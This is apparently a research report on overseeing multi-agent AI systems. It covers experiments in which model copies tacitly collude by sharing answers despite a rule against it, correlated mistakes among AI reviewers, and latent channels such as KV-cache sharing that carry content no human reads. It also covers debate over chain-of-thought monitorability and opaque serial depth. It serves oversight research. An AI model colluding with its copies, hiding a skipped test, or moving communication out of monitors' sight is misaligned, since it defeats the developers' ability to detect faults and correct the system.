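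When no option stands out, a group's early choices can determine what it does later. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), whose authors include Henry Price and Andrea Baronchelli, reports that separate populations of agents settled on different names for objects with no distinguishing features. An overseer who knows a model's weights may be able to predict which option two new copies will both choose. To predict what a group will do after its members have interacted, the overseer will also need to see the history of those interactions.

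### Rules and capability

The rule against sharing answers reduced collusion but did not end it. Tan and colleagues ran 14 models in swarms of 16, with and without the rule. The rule lowered the collusion rate in eight models, raised it in two and made no clear difference in four. Gemma colluded in 73 percent of its chances with the rule and 62 percent without it. The rule may have given Gemma's copies the idea, but the experiment does not establish this.

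Claude Opus 4.6 followed the rule completely. Without the rule, the copies settled on one title and used each other's answers 55 percent of the times they could. The prompt no longer forbade this, so it wasn't collusion, but it shows that the copies had been able to coordinate all along. A test in which copies follow a rule therefore reveals little about how well they would coordinate if they stopped following it. Two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly used the wiki with or without the rule.

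More capable models did not collude more. Tan and colleagues ranked the 14 models by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They found no clear trend without the rule, while under the rule the more capable models colluded less, but largely because the four Claude models obeyed it. The result fits Aharon and colleagues' finding that more reasoning does not improve tacit coordination.

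This evidence comes from one kind of quiz, and the largest swarms used only open models with up to 32 billion weights. More capable models tend to learn faster from examples in their context, so precedent could affect them more strongly, but nobody has yet tested that with 128 copies of a leading model.

In some games, the prompt described the other players as copies with the same weights and instructions, rather than just as other instances of the same agent. This raised Gemma's collusion rate by 18 points in swarms of four, but by less than 5 in swarms of 16 or more. Gemma's copies nearly always chose the same title under both descriptions. Collusion rose in small swarms because the copies were more willing to post.

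### Mixing two models

Coordination is harder in a swarm made of two models, because the models tend to choose different titles. Qwen3-8B's most common choice was a state's name followed by "construction occupation share", which Gemma never used. A Qwen copy and a Gemma copy chose the same title with probability 0.054, compared with 0.30 for two Qwen copies and 0.64 for two Gemma copies.

Let *x* be the share of Gemma copies in a large swarm. Two copies picked at random are both Qwen with probability (1 − *x*)², both Gemma with probability *x*², and one of each with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). Their chance of a match is therefore

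0.30(1 − *x*)² + 0.054 · 2*x*(1 − *x*) + 0.64*x*².

For an even mix this is 0.26, while the average of the two unmixed swarms is 0.47. The shortfall is not special to these two models. If *p*ₜ and *q*ₜ are again the shares of each title, the mix falls below the weighted average by

*x*(1 − *x*) Σ (*p*ₜ − *q*ₜ)².

This cannot be negative, and in a mixed swarm it is zero only if both models choose every title equally often.

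The collusion rate fell less than the match rate. In even mixes of Qwen and Gemma, the collusion rate was 15 percentage points below the weighted average with 4 copies, 11 points below with 8 and 6 points below with 16. Each model's copies behaved like a smaller swarm. When four Qwen copies played alongside four Gemma copies, the Qwen seekers colluded in about 40 percent of chances, close to the 37 percent for four Qwen copies alone. As the swarm grows, each half becomes large enough to find answers without the other.

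In small swarms, an even mix also colluded less than Qwen alone, the less collusive of the two models. Two Qwen and two Gemma copies colluded in 29.5 percent of opportunities, compared with 36.9 percent for four Qwen copies. With 16 copies, the even mix no longer had an advantage, colluding in 59.8 percent of opportunities compared with 58.4 percent for Qwen alone. Mixes of three models did somewhat better, colluding 9 to 16 percentage points less than the weighted average. Mixing models is therefore a useful safeguard, but a developer would still have to check how each model behaves alone.

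### Where silent coordination is weak

Having many copies helps on the wiki, because a seeker needs only one holder to choose the same title, but it makes coordination harder when every copy has to agree. If each copy independently chooses the most obvious option 90 percent of the time, two copies both choose it 81 percent of the time, ten all choose it 35 percent of the time, and 128 all choose it about once in 700,000 tries. Tan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues in which larger groups coordinated worse when every agent had to select the same target at the same step.

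Agreement is also weaker when the partner is unfamiliar or the target is complicated, as a detailed plan would be compared with an obvious page title. Other 2026 work that Tan and colleagues cite found weaker agreement when models had to agree on one exact scheme for hiding messages, and when they played with an unfamiliar model.

Real agents have many more places to meet than the quiz allows. In the Schelling Atlas, Schmotz and colleagues give groups of two, three and ten agents web access without naming a meeting place, then map where the agents meet. Tan and colleagues describe the project as concurrent with their own. Its setup is closer than the quiz to the conditions in which OpenAI's agents found the German wiki.

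Copies also cannot use a Schelling point to share a fact that only one of them knows. Copy C might correctly guess that A tends to skip slow tests, but to find out whether A skipped one on Tuesday, it would need some trace of what A did. Similarly, the random numbers in Tan and colleagues' game had to appear on a page.

### Mistakes that need no coordination

Checkers can make common-mode errors, like the rounding fault that both of the payment company's reviewers missed, without a channel, a meeting place or any intent to make them. The shared cause can be the weights, the instructions or the difficulty of the task itself.

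Engineers faced this problem long before language models. One way to make software more reliable is to have several teams write the same program separately and take a vote among their outputs. This works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption by having students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program for a hypothetical missile-defence system from the same specification. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on one million test inputs.

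The programs were reliable, failing on average on fewer than one input in 1,000. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as if their failures had been independent. The students had tended to go wrong on the same difficult parts of the problem. Their programs' failures were correlated even though the programs had separate authors, which copies of one model do not have.

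### How alike are language models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In one set of results, covering 71 models, pairs matched 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a larger set, covering 349 models, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

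Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. Two closely related Llama models gave the same answer on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, adding a second checker may therefore help less, even though each checker may be better on its own.

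This also distorts evaluations. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the same company. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges favour models like themselves. Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy and takes account of the probability each model gives to each option.

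The consequences can accumulate across many decisions. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent, would have got none.

Later studies found the same pattern in other fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

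*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If three forecasters have equally large errors with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the error variance by (1 + 2*r*)/3. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging reduces the variance by only 15 percent, rather than the 67 percent it would if the errors were independent.

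All these figures are for different models. Copies of one model are probably at least as alike when they have the same instructions and material, though random token sampling will stop them from failing in exactly the same way every time. None of these studies measured how often two copies miss the same fault in a piece of code. We can't infer that rate from Kim and colleagues' 60 percent, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.

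### Three reviewers who each miss 10 percent

A simple model shows how much a shared cause matters. Suppose the payment company adds a third reviewer, and each reviewer misses a fraction *p* of faults. For a fraction *ρ* of faults, the three act as one reviewer and either all catch the fault or all miss it. For the rest, their misses are unrelated. With *k* reviewers, the chance that everyone misses a fault is

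*ρp* + (1 − *ρ*)*p*ᵏ.

For two reviewers, this is the same as the earlier formula for misses with correlation *r*, with *ρ* in place of *r*. With three reviewers and *p* = 0.1, the results are:

| Reviewers | *ρ* | Faults that all three miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.1% |
| Partly alike | 0.3 | 3.1% |
| Identical | 1 | 10% |

Even a modest overlap makes joint failure about 31 times as likely as it would be for independent reviewers.

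Real reviewers may fail together without behaving like a single reviewer, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose each reviewer has an 80 percent chance of missing one fault in eight and always catches the rest. Each reviewer still misses 10 percent of faults overall. But all three miss 0.125 × 0.8³, or 6.4 percent, even if their misses on any particular fault are independent. Knight and Leveson's students probably failed together for a similar reason. Replacing copies with different models would not help with faults that are hard for every model to detect.

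The formula also shows why adding copies helps so little. As *k* grows, the second term approaches zero but the first doesn't change, so the share of faults that every reviewer misses can't fall below *ρp*. With *ρ* at 0.3, adding a fourth reviewer would reduce that share from 3.07 to 3.01 percent. Keeping three reviewers and lowering *ρ* to 0.1 would reduce it to 1.1 percent.

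## How can models pass internal states to each other, and how much do these carry?

Researchers have built several systems in which models exchange hidden states or KV caches instead of text. Copies of one model can do this without extra training. These systems are usually several times faster than ones that exchange text, and about as accurate or slightly more so. A cache is tens of thousands of times as large as the text it came from, but the text determines most of what the cache holds. In a 2026 test on standard benchmarks, copies that received the cache for the wrong question mostly did about as well as copies that received the right cache.

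### What can one model send another?

*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen works on latent communication that had appeared by mid-July 2026. It compares them by what the sender transmits, which layers of the two models each method connects, and how the receiver combines the numbers it receives with its own.

The smallest message is an embedding, the list of numbers that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. The CIPHER method sends an average of the embeddings of every token the sender might have written next, weighted by how likely each one was. The receiver therefore gets some information about alternatives that a single written token would leave out. Other methods send hidden states, which also reflect how the sender has processed what it read. Nine of the eighteen works send KV caches. These are the largest messages, but ordinary software for running models already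 stores and moves them, so developers have much of the code they need.

Copies may also share a cache just to save work. If ten copies must read the same manual, one can read it and give the others its cache. Liu treats this separately from communication, because the receivers may learn only what they would have learned by reading the manual themselves.

Liu expects latent messages to work best between closely linked agents that share a model, when speed matters and no user needs to see the message. Text remains better for final answers and for anything people must review. If agents split their communication this way, an overseer could read the conclusions but not the intermediate messages, where copies A and B at the payment company would mention a skipped test.

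### Hidden states in place of words

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Interlat. One model, the sender, writes a plan for a task. For each token in the plan, the software keeps the last-layer hidden state, which is the list of numbers from which the sender chose that token. The software sends these lists instead of the words.

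On the receiver's side, a small neural network called an adapter rescales the lists. The software inserts them into the receiver's input between two marker tokens, where the embeddings of the plan's words would otherwise go. The receiver then runs as usual and writes its next action in text.

Du and colleagues had to train the receiver to use these messages. They mixed hidden states with ordinary word embeddings in varying proportions so that the receiver could learn the new format gradually. They also rewarded it for responding differently when it got a message from a different task. For roughly the first 2,000 training steps, the receiver treated right and wrong messages alike, then quickly learned to tell them apart. Without the adapter, the system completed only about 4 percent of its tasks.

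In ALFWorld, a simulated household, an agent has 20 steps to finish a chore. With Interlat, a Qwen2.5-7B receiver completed 70.5 percent of tasks like those in training and 65.4 percent of unfamiliar ones. The same model trained on full written plans completed 67.1 and 64.9 percent. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Interlat scored 36.9 percent and the model trained on written plans scored 38.4 percent, although Interlat was slightly ahead on the hardest problems.

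The largest gain was in speed. A full message took 9.19 seconds to produce, while one cut to eight hidden states took 0.39 seconds, about 24 times faster. Training the sender to write short messages reduced the time further, to 0.20 seconds. These eight-state messages raised success on familiar tasks to 66.4 percent, from 62.1 percent with no message. On unfamiliar tasks, success was 60.5 percent with these messages and 62.2 percent with no message, a difference within the margin of error.

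Interlat tested whether the content of messages matters by giving the receiver a message from a different task. The receiver's success rate fell to 61.4 percent on familiar tasks and 61.9 percent on unfamiliar ones, about the same as with no message. This suggests that the receiver used the content of the right messages. But its training had rewarded it for reacting differently to wrong messages, which may explain part of the fall.

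### Joining one copy's cache to another's

If a developer gives copy B a cache that copy A computed, B will continue as if it had read everything A read and wrote, because a model has access to earlier tokens only through its cache.

Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Primitives*, pass internal states between agents that solve, criticise, plan and vote. Agent A reads its instructions and the question and writes its answer. The software then joins A's keys and values from every layer to those that agent B computed from its own instructions. B writes its text from the combined cache.

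The software has to adjust A's keys for their new positions. Many current models mark a token's position by rotating its key through an angle proportional to that position. If B's instructions fill positions 1 to 300, A's first token has to move from position 1 to position 301, so the software rotates each of A's keys by the angle for 300 more positions. Without this correction, the score of one 70-billion-parameter model on HumanEval+, a programming test, fell from 85.3 to 31.1 percent.

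LatentMAS, which Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, removes the writing as well. The sender reads the question and its role, and computes a last-layer hidden state *h*. Normally the software would now pick a token. In LatentMAS it converts *h* into a new input,

*e* = *hW*, with *W* ≈ *W*ₒᵤₜ⁺ *W*ᵢₙ,

and runs the model again on *e*. Here *W*ᵢₙ is the table that turns tokens into inputs, *W*ₒᵤₜ is the table that scores possible next tokens, and the plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse, the nearest equivalent of an inverse for a table that has none. The conversion is needed because a model's outputs do not look like its inputs. Zou and colleagues compute *W* once from the existing weights, so they don't have to train anything.

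The sender repeats this up to 80 times, and 40 to 80 steps worked best. The results are its "latent thoughts", reasoning steps that are not put into words. The software then passes the whole cache, which covers the text the sender read and its latent thoughts, to the next agent. In the basic version, a planner, a critic and a refiner work in turn this way, and only the fourth agent, the solver, writes any text. *SkillMem* (2026), by other researchers, uses this design as the base for agents with an external memory of skills.

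The two systems differ in how much reasoning they allow without writing tokens. In Agent Primitives, the agents still write tokens, so passing a cache adds little to opaque serial depth, the measure Redwood Research proposed. LatentMAS feeds each top-layer result back into the bottom layer without writing a token. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so 40 latent steps allow 1,440 consecutive layers of computation, and three agents working in turn allow about 4,300.

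### Why are copies easier to connect than different models?

To search a cache, a model compares a list of numbers called a query with the stored keys. This works only if each position means the same thing in the query as in the keys. Copies of a model meet this condition automatically because they compute both with identical weights. Different models don't necessarily meet it, even if their lists are the same length. For example, a developer could shuffle the order of the numbers in a model's values and adjust the later weights to compensate. The altered model would write exactly the same text as before, but the original model could no longer use the altered model's cache.

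Different models therefore need a translator. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) built one in *Cache-to-Cache*. Both models read the same question. The software matches their tokens, since different models may split a word differently, and pairs their layers, starting from the last. A trained network then combines the two caches and adds the result to the receiver's cache. A switch for each layer can turn this off where it does harm. The weights of both models stay fixed.

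In the main tests, the receiver was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, paired with three different senders. Averaged over four sets of multiple-choice questions, it scored 3.1 to 5.4 points higher with the translated cache than with a text analysis written by the sender. With one sender, combining the caches took 0.09 seconds per question, compared with 1.3 seconds for writing the analysis.

Only part of this gain came from the sender's knowledge. Fu and colleagues also used the same model as both sender and receiver, so the sender had no knowledge of its own to add. The average score was 46.4 percent, compared with 41.5 percent for the receiver trained alone and 47.9 percent with a different sender. About three quarters of the improvement therefore appeared without a second model. The extra network seems to help the receiver make better use of what it has already read.

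The table compares the four systems with versions that exchange text.

| System | What it sends | Accuracy | Speed and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlat | Last-layer hidden states | 3.3 points higher on familiar tasks, 0.5 on unfamiliar ones | Shortened messages ready about 24 times sooner |
| LatentMAS | Caches with latent thoughts | 2.8 to 4.6 percent higher on average | About 4 times faster, with 71 to 84 percent fewer tokens |
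| Agent Primitives | Caches from written text | 10 to 13 points higher on one mathematics test | Time and tokens cut by a factor of 3 to 4 |
| Cache-to-Cache | Translated caches | 3.1 to 5.4 points higher on average | About 2.5 times faster |

Liu warns against ranking methods by such figures, since the models, hardware and comparisons differ. Results also vary widely around the averages. Zou and colleagues list 24 results for the Qwen3 models in their four-agent chain, ranging from 1.6 points worse than text to 5.4 points better, with an average gain of only about 1.5 points. Most of the improvement over a single model comes from using several agents, whether or not they communicate in text. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Qwen3-8B scored 53.0 percent alone, 75.0 percent as a chain of agents that exchanged text, and 75.3 percent with LatentMAS.

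The results also depend on the model. Jin and colleagues tested LatentMAS on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where it scored 10 points lower on average than the model alone. Their own system gained 6 points on the same model and 12 to 16.5 points on three smaller Qwen3 models. Some of these gains come from GPT-5.2, which chose how to arrange the agents for each question.

All four systems use open models of modest size, because when a company offers a model only through its own servers, only the company can access the model's internal states.

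### How big is a cache?

Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Suppose that each layer has 8 sets of keys and values, called heads, that each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, and that each number takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes. The cache for one token then takes up

32 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes,

where the first 2 is for having both a key and a value. This is about 131 kilobytes, or a little over a million bits. The token itself carries at most 17 bits, so its cache is more than 60,000 times as large. A hidden state in a model of this kind typically has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, it takes up about 8 kilobytes, nearly 4,000 times as much as the token.

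A 20-word message of 27 tokens could fit in 58 bytes, but its cache would take up 3.5 megabytes. If all 63,000 ordinary messages on OpenAI's July message board were this long, their caches would total more than 200 gigabytes.

Large caches take time to move, which is why latent communication isn't always faster. Liu gives a simple condition. If *S* is the size of the message and *B* the speed of the connection, sending the cache pays only when

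time saved > setup time + *S*/*B* + time to align + time to insert.

The cache for 1,000 tokens is 131 megabytes. A data-centre link at 10 gigabits a second moves it in a tenth of a second, which may well be less than the time the receiver would need to read the text. A 100-megabit office connection takes more than 10 seconds. Copies on the same chip may not have to move anything, since they can read the same memory. Fast latent communication is therefore most practical where copies already run in one company's data centre.

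### Why is size not the same as information?

A model's weights and the text it has read and written determine every number in its cache, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The cache therefore adds almost no information for someone who already has the weights and the text. Similarly, a short program can print a million digits of the square root of 2, but the printout adds no information for someone who has the program and knows the input was 2.

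Let *T* be a text of *n* tokens and *C* = *f*(*T*) the cache that a model computes from it. A function cannot have more entropy than its input, so

*H*(*C*) ≤ *H*(*T*) ≤ 17*n* bits.

Each token's million bits of cache therefore hold at most 17 bits of information about anything outside the model. If the text is on record, an overseer with the model's weights can recompute the cache by running the text through the model. Sending the cache saves the receiver the work of reading the text, but it adds no facts that are missing from the record.

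The bound does not measure how easy those facts are to find. Copy A might read 10,000 lines of payment code and represent internally that one function looks unsafe. That representation follows from the code and the weights, so it is not new information in the mathematical sense. A human engineer reading the same code could still miss the unsafe function, while copy B might be able to use copy A's representation directly from the cache.

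The record also has to include everything the sender read before the part it passed on, because the cache for that part can hold information from the earlier text. Fu and colleagues showed this in a single model. They had it read some worked examples and then a question, then deleted the part of the cache that covered the examples. The model still answered 62.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 58.4 percent when it had never seen the examples and 63.4 percent when it kept the full cache.

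At the payment company, A could read a report of a skipped test, then read the instructions that every copy receives, and pass B only the cache for the instructions. The instructions would be familiar and harmless, but the cached numbers could still contain traces of the report because A computed them after reading it. The engineer would need A's full context to recompute the numbers.

Latent thoughts, however, leave no text from which to recompute the cache. A transcript of a LatentMAS chain contains the question, the agents' instructions and the final answer, but no tokens for the steps in between, so running the model on it in the normal way would not reproduce the cache that the planner gave the critic.

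An overseer who knew the exact procedure could still rerun it. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, point out that the senders in LatentMAS make no random choices, so the same inputs always produce the same latent thoughts. Those thoughts cannot contain facts that were missing from the inputs. But rerunning the sender would give the overseer another set of numbers to interpret, not written reasoning. Rerunning would fail if the sender made random choices or had started from a cache that nobody saved.

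The caches in Agent Primitives come from written text, and Jin and colleagues assume that an agent continues from a cache in about the same way as from the text behind it. Yet on AIME25, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, agents that exchanged caches scored 10 to 13 percentage points higher than the same arrangement of agents exchanging text. The two groups probably did not receive the same material, because a cache covers the sender's whole session, including its instructions and working, while a text message usually contains only what the sender chose to pass on. If that explains the gain, a developer could get part of it by sending longer texts. The test is also small, so a gain of 10 points is only three more correct answers.

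Zou and colleagues make a stronger claim about capacity, proving that, under certain assumptions, a text would need at least 377 tokens to express what one latent step in Qwen3-8B can. You get the same figure by treating the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state as independent three-way choices, worth about 6,500 bits in total, and dividing by the 17 bits in a token. The proof covers what a hidden state could hold, but it takes experiments to find out whether models put that much into one and whether the receiver can use it.

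### What happens when the receiver gets the wrong cache?

Cheng and colleagues ran such an experiment in August 2026. They gave the receiver in LatentMAS a question as usual, but sometimes replaced the senders' cache. The replacement was a cache the senders had produced for another question, a cache of zeros, or random numbers with a similar average and spread. If the gains come from information about the question in the cache, swapping in a cache for another question should remove them.

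They measured this with the difference

*τ* = (accuracy with the right cache) − (accuracy with another question's cache).

Both kinds of cache are equally well formed, and the receiver sees the same set of caches over the whole test. The only difference is which cache goes with which question, so *τ* measures the value of having the right content.

Answering the first set of questions required information that only the sender had. The sender read four invented facts, each linking two made-up seven-letter words, and the receiver had to say which of the four first words went with a given second word. Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs when it received the cache from the relevant list. When the cache came from a similar but irrelevant list, it was right about a quarter of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

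When given another question's cache, the receiver did worse than guessing, answering about 11 percent of questions correctly. It was following the wrong list, and in 64 percent of cases it gave the answer that would have been right for that list. Four other models showed the same pattern. The weakest of them, Mistral-Nemo-12B, still answered about 85 percent of questions correctly with the right cache. So the receiver uses the information in the cache even when it is misleading.

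On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problem alone, the effect all but disappeared. These are the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Benchmark | Right cache | Another question's cache | All zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 96.6% | 97.0% | 96.2% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 75.2% | 74.8% | 60.5% |

On the medical questions, nearly all the benefit came from having a normal cache of any kind, and almost none from its content. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with a cache about another patient's illness lowered the score by only 0.4. The 14.7-point drop alone could therefore be mistaken for strong evidence that the agents were sharing useful information. Random numbers reduced the score to zero, so the cache certainly affected the receiver.

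In one case the message lowered accuracy. Qwen3-4B scored 88.3 percent on ARC-Challenge when it received the right cache and 95.8 percent when it received zeros instead.

In each of seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, Cheng and colleagues could rule out a content effect larger than 2.8 points. They took this threshold from the average gain over text that Zou and colleagues report. If that figure is a relative gain, the threshold is generous, because the average difference in points is closer to 1.5. With a threshold of 1.5 points, they could still rule out a larger effect in four of the seven combinations. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the right cache gave a small but real advantage of 1.5 points. Results for Mistral-Nemo-12B showed no clear advantage but were too variable to rule one out.

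A separate audit of LatentMAS, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), also concludes that overall accuracy does not show what a latent message contributes. It found that opposing effects can produce similar overall accuracy.

Other channels carried much less. Cheng and colleagues tested a released version of Cache-to-Cache with the invented facts, and the receiver did no better than with an irrelevant list. This is a hard test for Cache-to-Cache, because its developers trained it for cases where both models read the same text, but it shows that a translator can improve scores without being able to pass on a new fact. A third system, KVComm, sends the caches of only some layers (11 of 36 in this test). Its receiver answered about 32 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 23 percent when it got another question's cache.

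### What the audit means for claims about bandwidth

Latent messages could in principle carry thousands of times as much information as text, and systems that use them score slightly higher on benchmarks. For LatentMAS, the audit shows that the gain on the benchmarks it covers can't be attributed to this extra capacity, because the gain hardly depends on which message arrives. Before crediting an improvement to a richer channel, researchers should test whether it persists when the receiving model gets the wrong messages.

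The perfect scores on invented facts don't show high bandwidth either. Choosing one of four answers takes 2 bits. Even if the receiver could have recited the whole list, eight random seven-letter words contain at most about 263 bits, while the cache that delivered them was millions of bits in size. Text could have conveyed the facts just as well. The receiver also answered every question correctly when Cheng and colleagues put the facts in its prompt as words, though they did this to check that the task was possible, not to compare the two channels. With the facts in its prompt, the receiver gave the right answer even when the cache contained a different list.

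The experiment's invented facts are more relevant to oversight than its benchmark questions. Benchmark questions give every agent the same information, so the agents have little to tell each other. Copies in a working swarm have different information because they read different files and run different tests. When the copies in the experiment had different information, a cache passed from one to another delivered the content almost without error, even though the copies had not been trained to share caches.

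Nobody has yet established the most such a channel can deliver. Cheng and colleagues have released their test, which other researchers could extend by giving the sender longer and longer lists of random facts until the receiver starts to make mistakes. That would measure bandwidth by the number of facts received, which matters more to an overseer than the number of bytes sent.

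## Are the leading AI systems moving away from readable communication?

Within a single instance, leading AI systems are moving somewhat away from readable reasoning, because the newest models can do more reasoning without writing it down. There is no public sign of a similar change in how instances communicate with each other. As of early December 2026, no leading developer has disclosed that its deployed agents exchange hidden states or KV caches, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote to each other in text. But companies publish little about how their internal agents are connected, so the lack of disclosure is only weak evidence that no such change has happened.

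### What OpenAI changed in Astra

In early September 2026, the week OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a design called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, explains that an ordinary transformer sends each token's data through its layers once, while a looped one sends the data through some of the same layers several times before it produces the next token. The result of each loop goes to the next as numbers rather than text.

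All of this happens inside one instance. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) points out that looping passes nothing more from one token to the next than ordinary transformers do. If copy A at the payment company had this design, it could compute for longer before each word of a message to B, but the message would still be in words.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other critics told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry-wide standard. The technology news site TNW (2026) notes that people on both sides of the dispute had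 helped write Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper, which called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki agreed that monitoring chains of thought was becoming harder, but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture.

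Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical explanations of language models, also thought the alarm was overdone. He argued that reusing layers does not suppress written reasoning. It may let a model write fewer steps, but so would making the model bigger. By this argument, a model that runs 32 layers twice should be no harder to monitor than one that runs 64 layers once.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that OpenAI might be using few loops for now and could raise the number later. A company can't add layers to an ordinary model without more training, but it might be able to run a looped model's layers more times with little or no extra training. One small research model, Huginn, could make use of up to 64 loops, but larger looped models have used fewer. The forum post's writer got a summary of the literature from an AI model and had mostly not checked it. According to that summary,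 Ouro used four loops and the largest looped model, with 20 billion parameters, used two. The writer guesses that Astra uses three or four. If more loops bring little benefit at this scale, the ability to add them matters much less.

### Measuring how far a model can compute without writing

Pachocki's reply was about opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation a system can perform without passing through readable text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns an earlier Google DeepMind idea into an exact definition. It treats the system as a circuit of gates that each combine two numbers into one. A path through the circuit is opaque if it never passes through readable output. The system has an opaque serial depth of at most *D* if some equivalent circuit with no more than 10²⁶ gates has no opaque path longer than *D*.

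Adding eight numbers, for example, takes seven additions but has a depth of only three. The circuit can add four pairs at once, then add the four results in two pairs, then add the last two. Most of a transformer's work consists of long sums like this, so making its layers wider adds little depth. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, hidden states of *d* numbers and a context of *n* tokens, Redwood estimates the depth as

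*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *n* + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. A model with 80 layers, hidden states of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 80 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 6,880. Running the whole stack twice for each token would double that to 13,760. No open model that reasons in written text exceeds 17,000. If the same model instead fed its hidden state back to the first layer 1,000 times without writing a token, its depth would be nearly 7 million.

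Redwood counts tokens as readable if the model first learned to use them by predicting material that people can understand, and if its developers have not since added new symbols or redesigned the model to use the tokens for another kind of data. Under this generous rule, a model whose chain of thought turned into private jargon during training would have the same depth as before. Redwood chose the rule so that a company could calculate the depth before training. The measure therefore shows how long a model can go without writing, but not whether anyone will understand what it writes.

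Redwood estimates that ordinary growth in training raises depth by about 22 percent a year, doubling it every three to four years. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about three and a half years before Astra. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is no deeper than expected from this trend for a model without loops.

That does not settle whether the depth is safe. Fabien Roger once proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 operations in a row without producing text. By Roger's count, GPT-3 performed about 400, so the rule would allow it 250 loops. Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate, thinks such limits are far too loose. Experts on circuit complexity had told Irving that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low.

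Small increases may also matter more than they appear to. The forum post cites experiments on open models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task a model could do without written reasoning. At that rate, twice as many layers would allow tasks about six times as long. But the post's writer, who worked on the experiments, isn't very confident in the figure and expects loops to help less than new layers do.

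### Why depth can miss communication between copies

Suppose copy A gives copy B its KV cache. At each layer, B looks up the keys and values that A stored for that same layer. A chain of computation can therefore cross from A to B partway up the stack, but it continues upwards from the layer it had reached and never returns to the bottom, so the longest chain still passes through the 80 layers only once.

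In the formula, joining caches only makes the context longer. If one copy could read the caches of 1,024 copies, each covering 131,072 tokens, *n* would rise to 2²⁷ and the depth to 80 × (52 + 27 + 17), or 7,680. That is only 12 percent deeper than a single copy, even though the copy could now use the internal states of a thousand others without exchanging any text. A company could report this small rise accurately without revealing that its agents had stopped using text.

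Redwood therefore suggests a second measure, the total computation that a group of models can do while connected by anything other than readable tokens. In this example, this measure would rise about a thousandfold. It would also detect when models that already reason at length without writing switch from exchanging text to exchanging internal states, which depth alone does not reliably capture. Redwood thinks that developing such models may take a lot of research, but that connecting them through internal states might then be very easy.

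Copies of ordinary models can already share caches without retraining, so communication between copies could become unreadable even if each copy's own reasoning stayed in plain English. A promise to avoid looped or recurrent designs would not prevent this.

### What tests of Astra found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in how well a monitor can understand the model from its chain of thought. In each test, Astra performed a task and the monitor, another model called GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The score is the rate at which the monitor detects the behaviour when it is present, multiplied by the rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. A monitor with rates of 80 and 90 percent would score 0.72, and one that flagged everything would score zero.

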